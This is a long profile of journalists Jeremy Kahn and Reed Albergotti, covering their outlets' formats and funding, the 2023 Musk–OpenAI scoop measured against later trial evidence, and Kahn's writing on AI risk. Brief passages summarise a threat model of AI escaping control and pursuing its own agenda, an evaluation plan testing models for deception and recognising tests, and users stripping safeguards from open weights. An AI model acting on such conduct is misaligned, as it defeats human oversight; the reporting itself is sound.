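# Jeremy Kahn, Reed Albergotti and the coverage of AI risk in Fortune and Semafor

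## The two reporters, their outlets and how their stories are built

Jeremy Kahn is the AI editor of Fortune, the American business magazine that Henry Luce created in 1930. Reed Albergotti is the technology editor of Semafor, a news site that former Bloomberg Media chief executive Justin Smith and former New York Times media columnist Ben Smith launched in October 2022. Both men cover the companies that build artificial intelligence, for readers who are largely executives and investors. Kahn leads the long-running newsletter Eye on AI and published the book *Mastering AI* in 2024. In March 2023, Albergotti broke the story of why Elon Musk had left OpenAI.

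A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable AI models. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A frame is what a news story presents as the problem, its cause, the parties with a stake in it and the remedy. Given the same facts about a delayed model, one reporter can frame the delay as a danger avoided and another as revenue lost.

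### Two careers

Kahn started at Fortune in New York in 1997 and stayed until 2004. His staff biography, Fortune's *Jeremy Kahn*, then lists a period as managing editor of The New Republic, four years reporting from New Delhi and eight years at Bloomberg, where he covered technology and wrote for Bloomberg Markets magazine. He returned to Fortune in 2019, well before ChatGPT made AI front-page news. He runs the AI coverage, hosts a weekly video programme, Fortune AI Weekly, with the reporter Beatrice Nolan, and co-chairs Fortune's Brainstorm AI conferences, according to a speaker biography, SXSW London's *Jeremy Kahn*.

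Albergotti has a background in investigative reporting. He spent 12 years at The Wall Street Journal, on beats from sports to white-collar crime, and in 2010 he uncovered emails that detailed doping on Lance Armstrong's cycling team. Talking Biz News says this work led to a bestselling book, *Wheelmen*. At The Information, a technology news site, he reported on sexual harassment in venture capital. SXSW's speaker biography, *Reed Albergotti*, links that coverage to a new California law protecting entrepreneurs. He then covered Apple and other device makers for The Washington Post until Semafor hired him to oversee its technology coverage. RAISE Summit's *Reed Albergotti* lists a George Polk Award among his honours.

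### An issue of Eye on AI, taken apart

The issue of 9 July 2024, *AI could deliver us a superpowered future* (Kahn, 2024), shows the usual layout. It opens with a signed first-person essay by Kahn. This one introduces his own book, published that day, and links to places to buy it. The essay is a column in which Kahn argues, recommends policies and tells readers what ought to scare them. Below his signature, a promotion, also in his voice, invites readers to Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in Singapore and offers half off the fee with a code that contains his name.

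The author then changes, and an easily missed line credits Fortune's Sharon Goldman with the news, the research item, the list of Fortune stories and the closing piece. Goldman's news section has three short items, on the Republican party's new platform, religious leaders signing an ethics pledge and the actor Nicolas Cage's fear of digital copies of himself. The research section covers one paper, in which five Princeton researchers argue that current tests of AI agents may reward systems that do well on the tests but badly in use. "Fortune on AI" links to four of the magazine's own stories, one of them by Kahn. Two of the calendar's four entries are Fortune conferences. The closing slot, "Brain Food", is a short essay, this time on the trend toward smaller language models, and Goldman begins it with what had been turning up in her inbox.

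Opinion appears openly at the top and more lightly at the bottom, without a label in either place. It also appears in the middle, where Goldman's item on the Republican platform reports a promise to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and calls this a sign that regulation has become politicised. That interpretation is reasonable, but readers have to notice for themselves that the item has moved from reporting to opinion.

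The layout dates back to at least January 2020, when *The ultimate guide to the state of today's A.I* (Kahn, 2020) had the lead, the news, the research, the Fortune links and the "Brain food", along with a column on who had changed jobs. The writer has varied. The newsletter's archive (Fortune, *Eye on AI*) shows Sage Lazzaro leading issue after issue in August and September 2023, and Nolan led one in May 2026. A sentence from Eye on AI is therefore Kahn's view only where Kahn signed that part.

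### Semafor's story format

Semafor tried to solve the labelling problem by design. Gina Chua, its executive editor at launch, explained the scheme in an article that follows it. Chua (2022), in *What is a Semaform, anyway*, divides a story into five parts:

- The News, for the facts
- The Reporter's View, for the writer's analysis
- Room for Disagreement, for a counterargument
- The View From, for the perspective of another place or group
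- Notable, for good work on the subject elsewhere

When Semafor launched, the Columbia Journalism Review noted that a section called "The Scoop" could replace "The News" if Semafor had the story first. Albergotti's articles often add "Know More", a section for background and further reporting.

Chua complained that ordinary articles mix fact and analysis so closely that readers cannot tell them apart, and that many leave out opposing views. In its launch statement, Semafor said it aimed to rebuild trust. In her own "Room for Disagreement" section, Chua conceded that some journalists, including the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, think the problem is how news spreads, and that a better article does nothing for people who never see it.

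*Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) shows how the parts work in practice. It covers a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI on its present course will kill everyone. "The News" has an interview with Yudkowsky and a summary of the book. "Know More" explains how the two think this would happen. The training techniques companies use to steer their models would stop working once a model is powerful enough. The model would then pursue an agenda nobody chose, in a world too networked for an off switch. Under "Reed's view", Albergotti writes that he is "still not an AI doomer". He puts the chance of such an end above zero but thinks it "probably very unlikely", and he concedes Yudkowsky and Soares's point that nobody understands well what goes on inside these models.

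Two passages in this story do not fit their section labels. Under "The News", Albergotti writes that the authors "leave no room for nuance or compromise", which is a verdict on the book and, by Chua's own rule, belongs further down. "Room for Disagreement" contains an extract from an anonymous Medium essay by a self-described computational physicist who argues against Yudkowsky. The extract disagrees with the book, so it supports Albergotti's view. The best challenge to that view comes from the authors, in the story's first two sections.

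The story also carries a correction to an earlier claim that 5% of AI researchers believe the technology will lead to extinction. In the survey, nearly 3,000 experts were asked how likely extinction is, and their median answer was 5%, which means that at least half of them put the chance at 5% or more. The error made a modest worry shared widely in the field look like a firm belief held by a few. Arranging a story under headings does not prevent factual errors like this one.

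Semafor does not require its reporters to use every part of its format. *Perplexity announces revenue sharing deal with publishers* (Albergotti, 2024) has no "Room for Disagreement" section and instead gives Albergotti's view and a colleague's, which differ mainly in emphasis. "The Scoop" raises a harder problem. Semafor promised "undisputed facts" under that heading, but an exclusive often depends on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the newsroom can check it when it is published. Readers can therefore take the heading to mean that the reporter regards the story as fact, but they learn only later, if at all, whether it is true.

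### Who reads and who pays

Fortune belongs to Chatchaval Jiaravanon, whose family owns the Thai conglomerate Charoen Pokphand. Nusca (2018), in *FORTUNE Sells to Thai Businessman for $150 Million*, reported on the magazine's own site that the publisher Meredith had agreed to sell it to him. The trade newsletter Flashes & Flames, in *Meredith sells Fortune*, put revenue at the time at about $100 million, with more than 60% from digital advertising and conferences. AdExchanger gave the same total for 2021 and credited much of it to branded content, which advertisers pay for. Fortune also sells subscriptions. More recently, Roush (2025), in *Inside the departure of Fortune's CEO*, relays an Adweek account, based on five unnamed people, that Fortune missed revenue targets and lost staff before its chief executive left.

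The conferences matter most for AI coverage because the people on stage are often the people in the stories. Fortune marketed its invitation-only 2020 Brainstorm A.I. meeting in Boston to executives who found the technology confusing. In July 2024, a week after the newsletter issue described above, Kahn published a story in which the chief executive of Runway, which makes AI video tools, urged Hollywood to embrace AI. The accompanying photograph shows the executive speaking at Fortune's Brainstorm Tech conference. Eye on AI also has a slot for a section sponsor.

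Semafor relies on events even more. Axios' *Semafor raises $30M at a $330M valuation* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at roughly $40 million, about half from events and half from advertising, which leaves almost nothing from subscriptions. The company called 2025 its first profitable year. In January 2026 it raised $30 million at a valuation of $330 million. The investors include Henry Kravis, a co-founder of KKR, and David Rubenstein of Carlyle, both private equity firms. Axios names no AI company among the investors, none of whom received a board seat. At its launch Semafor described its audience as "college-educated readers". By 2026 it had a section called CEO Signal and a large annual conference, Semafor World Economy.

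Morrissey (2026) writes in *The events bargain* that companies wanting to influence policy pay such a business to be in a room with the officials who make it, and that the newsroom's name helps to fill the room. Morrissey has spent much of his career in events-based media and finds little of this shocking. He was responding to the news in November 2026 that Semafor had paid Jason Miller, a former Trump official, $100,000 to help book speakers. Rachel Oppenheim, Semafor's chief commercial officer, answered that many media companies use outside bookers and that "We don't pay those speakers."

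That reply does not address the more awkward point. Katz (2026), in *The Real Cost of Semafor's $100,000 Speaker Booker Conflict*, notes that Semafor describes its journalists as insulated from commercial influence, and that the insulation worked against them here because reporters covering one of Miller's corporate clients did not know their employer was paying him. They therefore could not disclose the conflict. The affair had nothing to do with AI, but the same problem could arise with any sponsor or consultant, including one from the AI industry.

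### Money from AI companies and their backers

Semafor's best-known tie is to Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and for a time funded AI ventures. He supplied about $10 million of the roughly $25 million Semafor raised for its launch, making him its largest outside backer. Justin Smith said Bankman-Fried held "no actual shares", and The Daily Upside reported that converting his money into equity would have given him only a single-digit percentage stake. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Around then, Semafor reported that Musk had asked Bankman-Fried to roll a $100 million Twitter stake into the privately held company. Musk denied it and accused the outlet of a conflict of interest. According to Blockworks' *News Startup Semafor To Return Funds Linked to FTX Founder*, Smith told staff in a memo of 2 December that Bankman-Fried had no influence over coverage.

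In January 2023 Smith announced a plan to buy out Bankman-Fried's interest and hold the money in a separate account until the authorities said where it should go, PYMNTS reported. Nishant (2023) reported for Reuters in late May that Semafor had raised $19 million in replacement funds from Kravis, the Yahoo co-founder Jerry Yang and others. Bankman-Fried's $10 million was to go to FTX's creditors, according to Editor & Publisher's *Semafor banks $19 million in new funding*. Albergotti's report on Musk and OpenAI came out after Semafor had promised to part with the money but before it announced the replacement, when Musk already had a public grievance against the site.

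Semafor's next tie was to Microsoft, a company on Albergotti's beat that had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. On 5 February 2024 Microsoft became the sponsor of Signals, a Semafor feed of breaking news with perspectives from other outlets. Neither side gave the price. Maher (2024), in *Semafor executive editor Gina Chua explains its Microsoft-sponsored 'Signals' format*, cites a Financial Times source who called the sum "substantial" for Semafor's business. Reporters on the feed could use a research tool that ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing. Chua said that Semafor's newsroom had built the tool, that nobody had to use it, and that reporters treated its summaries as pointers to be followed up. These answers concern control of the tool, not whether a sponsor's money might soften coverage of the sponsor. Nieman Lab, which follows the news business, raised a different doubt,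 asking "Which came first, the product or the money?"

Fortune's two confirmed AI deals are with smaller companies, not frontier labs. In July 2024 it joined a programme under which Perplexity, an AI search startup, shares advertising revenue with publishers whose work appears beside its ads. Albergotti reported the launch. The publishers' share was a double-digit percentage, and the parties disclosed no other financial terms. Four or five other publishers had held back after Forbes and Wired accused Perplexity of misusing their journalism, some because they feared a staff revolt. Fortune was still in the programme in 2025, when, according to Digiday, Perplexity set aside a further $42.5 million for publishers.

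Fortune's second deal, in May 2026, was with Parallel Web Systems, a startup that sells web access to AI agents. Parallel estimates how much each source contributed to a task an agent completed and pays the publisher accordingly. Fortune was a launch partner and also covered the launch in a story by Nolan, Kahn's co-host. Fortune (2026) disclosed in the story, in a parenthesis, that Parallel shares revenue with the magazine, but did not say how much.

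## The March 2023 report on why Elon Musk left OpenAI

Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and he and Altman were its co-chairs. On 20 February 2018 OpenAI announced that Musk was leaving the board. Both sides said he was leaving because of a conflict of interest, since his car company, Tesla, was developing AI for self-driving cars and would compete with OpenAI for researchers. OpenAI also said Musk would keep funding it.

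By early 2023 ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, and Musk was attacking it on Twitter for turning from a nonprofit into a business. Albergotti read the tweets and began asking people what had happened in 2018. He published his answer in the 24 March issue of the Semafor Tech newsletter (Albergotti and Matsakis, 2023).

### What Albergotti reported

Albergotti spoke to eight people familiar with the events and named none of them. By their account, Musk told Altman in early 2018 that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google, and proposed to take it over and run it himself. Altman and the other founders refused. Musk then left and stopped donating, having given $100 million of the roughly $1 billion he had promised over several years. In a farewell speech at OpenAI's offices, he cited a conflict of interest with Tesla, but few employees believed him. Albergotti acknowledged some truth in this explanation,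 since Tesla had already hired away Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's best researchers.

Without Musk's money, Albergotti wrote in the second half of the story, OpenAI could not pay to train AI models on supercomputers. Its costs were also about to rise, because it had decided to build on the transformer, a Google design that kept improving as developers fed it more data. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company, which limited what investors could earn and passed any excess to the nonprofit. Altman took no shares in it. Less than six months later Microsoft invested $1 billion, and the two companies built the supercomputer that trained the models behind ChatGPT. In his introduction to the newsletter, Albergotti concluded that Musk was complaining about a change he had helped to cause by breaking his promise.

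The sourcing varies from claim to claim. Albergotti credits "people familiar with the matter" for the takeover proposal, the unpaid pledge and Altman's lack of shares. He takes Altman's new title of president from tax documents and quotes OpenAI's own announcement of the capped-profit company. He gives no source for the statement that OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, has 1 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). He also doesn't say how many of the eight people were close to OpenAI and how many to Musk. Readers had reason to wonder, because OpenAI was under attack for becoming a business and the story allowed it to point to Musk as a reason. OpenAI declined to comment.

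Under "Reed's View", Albergotti argues that the quarrel has little to do with OpenAI's for-profit status and that Musk resents having left the most exciting company in technology. He attributes Musk's behaviour to ego and a desire for power, along with a sincere wish to see AI arrive safely. He sees Altman's job as a comeback after a failed first startup. This is Albergotti's interpretation, and he does not attribute it to the eight sources.

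The story has no "Room for Disagreement" section, and Musk's side appears only as tweets quoted under "Know More". An obvious point to include in the missing section was the possibility that Musk really did object to what his co-founders wanted to do with a charity, as he later argued in court.

### How the story spread

Fortune picked up the story the same day. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a 'jerk'* (Prakash, 2023) combined it with a podcast interview in which Altman had used that word. Prakash credited Semafor with reporting that Musk had offered to lead OpenAI and left when the founders turned him down, but did not mention that Semafor's sources were anonymous. The article also left out the unpaid pledge, the part of the scoop most damaging to Musk. Fortune could not reach Musk, and OpenAI declined to comment, as it had to Semafor.

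Gizmodo's *Elon Reportedly Pulled Out of OpenAI* did tell readers that the sources were unnamed, but it got the money wrong. Albergotti had written that Musk and other backers together pledged $1 billion, while Gizmodo said they had put in more than $1 billion. The true figure was far lower. OpenAI (2025), in a court brief that cites its tax filings, puts all charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million. Both outlets' articles made the story better known, but neither added a source of its own to support it.

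Musk did not respond to Semafor. On the day of publication, he tweeted "I'm sure it will be fine" and a meme about AI in the hands of a corporate monopoly, but did not dispute any of Albergotti's claims. He gave his own version of events under oath three years later.

### How the claims held up

Much better evidence has since come out. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and that December OpenAI (2024) published a timeline of the dispute that included many of the founders' emails and messages. OpenAI chose what to publish and wrote the captions while defending itself in court, so the emails deserve more trust than the captions. Musk and Altman both testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

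| Claim in March 2023 | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| In early 2018 Musk said OpenAI was fatally behind Google | His email of 31 January 2018 makes the same point | Confirmed |
| He proposed to take control, and the founders refused | Emails and testimony agree, but date the main fight to September 2017 | Confirmed, with the date corrected |
| He had promised about $1 billion | He acknowledged a commitment of up to $1 billion | Confirmed as an upper limit |
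| He had given $100 million | He testified to $38 million | Corrected |
| His payments stopped after he left | Regular gifts ended in May 2017, rent payments in 2020 | Corrected |
| Losing his money pushed OpenAI into the for-profit change | The founders were already planning a for-profit in mid-2017 | Unsettled |
| Microsoft invested $1 billion within six months of the change | OpenAI announced the investment in July 2019 | Confirmed |
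| Altman owned no part of OpenAI | He has no direct stake, but an indirect one through Y Combinator | Corrected in part |
| GPT-4 has 1 trillion parameters | OpenAI withheld details of the model | Unsettled |

The fight over control did happen, but mostly earlier than Albergotti reported, and it concerned a plan for a for-profit company, which he did not mention. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people, could be built with less than $10 billion in hardware. That was far more than a charity could expect to raise. The founders, including Musk, began to discuss a for-profit company. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat top players at the video game Dota, and that night Musk wrote that it was time for the next step.

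The four men negotiated for about six weeks. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and in September his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose. Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting. On 20 September they told Musk by email that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. He replied the same afternoon that he had had enough. Albergotti wrote simply that Brockman opposed the takeover. According to a later Wall Street Journal account, carried by To Vima, Altman first won over Brockman, who then brought in Sutskever.

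OpenAI's captions overstate the case in places. In its timeline, OpenAI accuses Musk of demanding "absolute control" and quotes his email about having initial control of the company, but it cuts the quotation before he adds "but this will change quickly". Musk testified at trial that he wanted four of seven board seats at first and expected new investors to dilute his share, as had happened at Tesla, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. Altman responded that Musk would not sign a contract promising to give up control, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Both sides accept that Musk asked for control at the start, but they disagree about whether he would have given it up.

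The Tesla proposal came next. According to OpenAI's timeline, Musk warned in January 2018 that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla. In the email printed below that entry, Musk predicts "certain failure relative to Google", but he does not mention a merger. The only ways forward he names are a major expansion of OpenAI, of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps of both. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that Musk had pushed for a merger, so the claim depends partly on testimony from Musk's opponent.

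Albergotti's version therefore seems to combine two episodes, a demand to control a new company in autumn 2017 and a warning about Google the following winter. People recalling events from five years earlier could easily confuse the two. The official explanation of 2018 also looks more credible than it did in the scoop. By OpenAI's own account, Musk said at his farewell meeting that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, so the conflict of interest was real, although the official explanation left out the quarrel.

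### The money and the for-profit company

The $100 million figure came from Musk, who had tweeted it nine days before the story appeared. Albergotti quoted the tweet and also used the number in his own reporting. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), Musk put his contribution at $38 million "in strict monetary terms" when OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned him. That is less than half the figure in Albergotti's story, though Musk argued that he had also given his ideas and his reputation.

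The date the payments stopped matters more. Musk's last quarterly gift, of $5 million, came in May 2017, nine months before he left the board, and he kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020, according to the live trial report that AIChief reposted from The Verge. In his angry email of September 2017, he said he would give nothing more until the others committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a startup. Albergotti writes that Musk "reneged", which suggests that he withdrew his money after losing a power struggle. The emails suggest that he was already withholding it during the struggle, partly as leverage and partly, if we believe him, because he no longer trusted his co-founders.

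The founders wanted a for-profit company before Musk left and before he threatened to cut them off, which weakens the causal chain in the second half of the scoop. In December 2018 Altman emailed Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. Altman had reason to sound confident to a former backer, but the email is hard to reconcile with the idea that the nonprofit could not pay its computing bills. Musk replied that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions every year. If he was right, his full pledge, spread over years, would not have been enough either.

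Musk's departure hurt OpenAI by raising doubts about whether it could still raise money, Altman testified, and may well have hastened the move to a capped-profit structure. It is much less likely that OpenAI would have remained a pure nonprofit if Musk had paid in full. A draft reply to Musk from October 2022, which OpenAI published, attributes the structure to the amount of capital OpenAI needed and does not mention a missing donation. The draft also says that the structure let the board cancel all equity if safety required it, which the scoop does not mention.

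The same evidence bears on Albergotti's opinion that the for-profit status was not the real issue. Musk had registered a for-profit company for OpenAI. When Altman sent him the draft announcement of the capped-profit company in March 2019, Musk asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest. The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI* (2026) reported his testimony that he had not read the "fine print" of the plan. According to Piedmont Exedra, he also said he had no problem with the 2019 and 2021 investments because OpenAI capped the returns.

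All this supports Albergotti's account, at least for the early years. But in his email of September 2017, Musk told the others either to leave and start something of their own or to carry on with OpenAI as a nonprofit. At trial, he argued that he had no objection to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a charity into one. He could sincerely hold that view and still have wanted to be in charge.

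The scoop's news section was more careful about Altman's shares than its opinion section, "Reed's View." Albergotti's sources told him that Altman took no equity in the for-profit company, and Altman still maintains that he has no direct stake. In "Reed's View," Albergotti went further, claiming that Altman did not own "even a tiny piece" of OpenAI and would make no money from it. Altman confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. He was describing his holdings in 2026, so the testimony does not establish what he held when Albergotti was writing.

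Albergotti took a risk by stating GPT-4's parameter count as fact. Gizmodo's article on the scoop noted that OpenAI had refused to share details of the model, citing competition and safety. Albergotti may have had a good source for the number, but he gave readers no way to judge it.

### What the trial decided

Musk and Altman gave the jury different reasons for the exit. Musk testified that he began losing trust in his co-founders in 2017. He said the "final straw" came when they went back on agreed terms, and he concluded that they wanted as much of the new company as possible for themselves. Altman testified that Musk left because he no longer believed OpenAI could succeed, according to Quartz (2026). Altman cited an email in which Musk put OpenAI's chance of mattering against Google at zero. Musk wrote it in December 2018, ten months after leaving, so the January warning is better evidence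 of what he thought when he left.

AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Altman also said he felt Musk had "abandoned us" and broken his promises. He told the court that the departure lifted the morale of employees who disliked Musk's "hardcore" approach, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The two remarks are compatible, but the second makes it harder to describe the exit simply as a blow to OpenAI.

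On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed the case. Musk had three years to sue under the law, and the jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the timing questions on their verdict form and did not decide Musk's allegations.

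The verdict therefore does not settle why Musk left, and a timely lawsuit might not have settled it either. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explained that if Musk had sued in time, the jury would have considered whether the founders had misused his donations and broken promises to him. It could have answered both questions without deciding what his motives were in February 2018.

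Kahn had expected Musk to settle at the last minute. In an analysis quoted in Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that he had long assumed "the lawsuit itself was the whole point" and was surprised that the case had come to trial. He noted that most legal analysts thought Musk would probably lose. By then the core of Albergotti's scoop had become the standard account. NPR's report on the verdict, WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), states as background that Musk wanted control, the others disagreed and he left, without mentioning Semafor. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk dismissed the ruling as a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California.

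## Jeremy Kahn's newsletter and book on the dangers of AI, 2023 to 2024

While Albergotti was digging into OpenAI's past, Kahn was using Eye on AI to work out how dangerous AI might become and how far to trust the companies building it. In the spring of 2023 he was unsure about the danger and cautiously pleased with the companies. By the end of 2024 he had written a book that treats extinction as the most remote of many dangers, and he had begun checking whether the companies kept their promises.

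### The newsletters of 2023

In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several nonprofits published a plan for testing AI models for extreme risks. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, deception, acquiring weapons and recognising when they are being tested. Companies would test their own models during training, outside auditors would test them again before release, and a reporting system like those for the side effects of medicines would collect incidents after release. In *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, Kahn (2023) thought these details mattered less than the fact that rival labs had agreed on anything, since competition was making them secretive.

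To show that the worry was spreading, Kahn cited a 2022 survey in which about half of the AI researchers put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, possibly including extinction, above 10%, while a quarter put it at zero. He also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google and now thought people might stumble into superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all humans combined, within twenty years. This is evidence of what experts believed, and they disagreed. Kahn wrote, "I am not sure who is right here," but argued that even a small chance of extinction justified having a few smart people work on preventing it. Near the end, he acknowledged that the most sensible course might be to stop building more powerful systems until people understood how to control them, but he settled for shared tests as better than nothing.

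Three weeks later he heard the opposite case at a Meta press event in Paris. Kahn reported in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called it "just preposterous" to think that people would lose control of a superintelligence before they noticed they had built one. LeCun compared debating AI safety in 2023 to debating the safety of jet engines in 1930, before anyone had invented them. Engineers later made jets extremely reliable, and he expected them to do the same for AI. He was confident that nobody would give great power to a system without first testing it thoroughly in isolation. The researchers in May had proposed roughly this kind of testing, which no law required.

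Kahn did not rebut LeCun, but he pointed out that Meta gave its models away and so had a commercial reason to oppose licensing. LeCun also predicted that developers would almost completely abandon large language models within a few years, but such models still underlie the leading chatbots in late 2026. Kahn was harder on the investor Marc Andreessen, whose essay that month divided people who warn of extinction into zealots and cynics. He accused Andreessen of attacking straw men and of being too relaxed about the harm existing systems could do.

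In July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven companies. Kahn (2023) identified several gaps in them in *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge*. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did nothing about people using existing models to write malware. Independent experts would do part of the testing, but nobody had said who would choose them. If a company broke its word, the government could do little except shame it in public.

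Kahn mainly criticized a promise about weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its output. Anyone who has a model's weights can run a copy and alter it. The companies agreed to release weights only after considering the security risks, yet Meta had already published those of its LLaMA 2 model. Kahn asked Meta how it reconciled the release with the promise. A spokesperson replied that open release spreads the benefits of AI and lets outsiders find and fix flaws, and that Meta had tested LLaMA 2 for safety. Kahn answered that users could adjust the weights until the safeguards were gone, and wrote that there was "no way to guarantee" the safety of open-source AI.

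He was right about the weights, but the point proves less than he suggested. LeCun had told him a month earlier that language models might have no safeguards that users could not easily get around, and this applies to closed models too. A company can still repair or withdraw a closed model after release, whereas Meta gives up that option.

The same issue ends with an essay on Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. Kahn argued that physicists in the 1940s knew roughly how a bomb would work, while nobody in 2023 knew what superintelligence would require or whether it would threaten humanity. That left time to make rules, though software is much easier to copy than a bomb and so harder to contain. He added that work on controlling superintelligence should not displace work on the harms AI was already doing, the position he later took in his book.

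### The argument of *Mastering AI*

For the book, Kahn interviewed Altman, Brockman and Sutskever of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He also spoke to dozens of startup founders, economists and philosophers, as well as artists and executives. In an onstage talk that Fortune (2024) posted online, the magazine's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, asked him whether he trusted the industry's leaders, and he said, "No, and none of us should." He did not think they were bad people, but they ran companies with profit motives and called for regulation while opposing the actual bills.

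*Mastering AI* (Kahn, 2024) begins with three differences between AI and most earlier inventions. People can use it for almost anything, it is spreading faster, and it competes with human intelligence, whereas engines competed only with muscle. The speed leaves people less time to adjust and make rules before the damage happens. Kahn then moves from the individual mind to friendships, jobs, the economy, democracy and war. Extinction comes last, in a chapter of about 15 pages in a book of roughly 250.

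Kahn considers the threat to people's own minds the biggest risk. He writes in *5 Dramatic Predictions for AI's Impact on Our Future* that people who navigate by GPS pay less attention to their surroundings, and that the Dutch psychologist Christof van Nimwegen found that people who solve problems with the help of software never develop good strategies of their own. Kahn expects chatbots to weaken critical thinking in the same way, especially when people use them to write, because he believes people work out what they think by writing it down. The studies he cites here concern older and simpler software, so extending their findings to chatbots is a plausible guess.

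Social skills could suffer in a similar way, because a chatbot companion has no needs and rarely argues. But in *Debunking AI myths*, a Masters of Scale podcast interview, Kahn said that chatbots seem to help people who have nobody to talk to, and that researchers had not yet compared them with human friends in a controlled study.

Kahn is optimistic about jobs. He told Shontell that mass unemployment was "a complete red herring". He argues that demand for accountants, lawyers and doctors exceeds supply, so software that makes them more productive will lower prices without putting them out of work. It could also let someone with a two-year bookkeeping degree do part of an accountant's job and rejoin the middle class. If companies instead use AI simply to replace people, the economy will still grow, but the owners will take most of the gains and inequality will get worse.

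A few large companies could also gain power over what people believe. *AI with hidden biases may be subtly shaping what you think* (Kahn, 2024), an excerpt from the book, describes a Cornell University experiment in which people wrote essays with an AI assistant that had a hidden viewpoint, and their own opinions shifted toward that viewpoint. An advertiser could pay for the same effect. Other dangers Kahn lists include fraud, cybercrime, misinformation, the loss of public trust, and rising tension between the United States and China.

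In his chapter on war, Kahn makes the less familiar argument that autonomous weapons could make wars spread to whole societies. As he explained on the data company Alation's podcast, if machines do the fighting at the front, destroying them does the enemy little harm, so each side has more reason to attack the factories, political leaders and chip supplies behind the lines. In Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024), he calls on governments to regulate these weapons.

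In the newsletter that launched the book, Kahn wrote that the dangers to skills, wages, trust and international relations all came from AI that already existed. He called the chance of a superintelligence threatening humanity "remote" but not zero. He wrote that the risk deserved some effort, as long as it did not crowd out work on more immediate problems.

### His remedies

Kahn thinks the most important remedy is to keep human judgment and empathy at the centre of decisions about policing, war, lending and welfare. He tells the story of Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the first chatbot, Eliza, in the 1960s and was dismayed by how readily people confided in it. Weizenbaum concluded that computers should never make certain decisions, however capable they became, because they have no lived experience and so no real empathy. Kahn agrees that AI is unlikely ever to have real empathy.

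He also wants to change how researchers measure AI. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed calling a computer intelligent if a questioner could not tell its typed answers from a person's. Researchers have compared software with people ever since, which in Kahn's view encourages them to build software that replaces people. He would have them test people and software working together. An accounting assistant would have to be tested on whether accountants who use it still catch fraud, not just on whether it can pass the accountants' exam. A medical system would have to improve patients' health, whereas American regulators often approve such systems after tests on old data.

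Satyen Sangani, Alation's chief executive, asked Kahn who would run such tests and decide what counts as a good result. An insurer may want a cheap visit while the patient wants to be well in ten years, and the party with the most money may get to choose. Kahn replied that professional bodies could set the standards, with some government help. Another difficulty comes from Kahn's own reporting. Research at NASA persuaded him that people who only monitor an automated system do it badly, so a poor joint score might reflect a badly designed job. And if the software alone did as well as the pair, an employer could use the result to justify removing the person.

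Kahn's robot tax would apply to a company only if it was making mass layoffs while deploying AI and increasing its profits. A failing business that cut jobs to survive would owe nothing. Some economists had suggested calculating how much advantage a machine has over a worker, but Kahn thought no tax office could do that. Under his proposal, the tax office would presume that AI caused the layoffs when the conditions were met, without having to prove it. In *5 Dramatic Predictions*, however, the test is growing sales instead of growing profits. The difference matters because a company can increase its sales for years while losing money.

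Sangani objected that companies lay people off for many reasons at once. He also recalled that when a law made American food companies label sesame, many of them added sesame flour to everything so that they would not have to clean their production lines. Kahn's presumption avoids the problem of proof, but it taxes some companies whose layoffs had nothing to do with AI. Companies also have an obvious way to avoid the tax, because they can shrink without mass layoffs by not replacing people who leave. A startup that never hires those workers has nobody to lay off.

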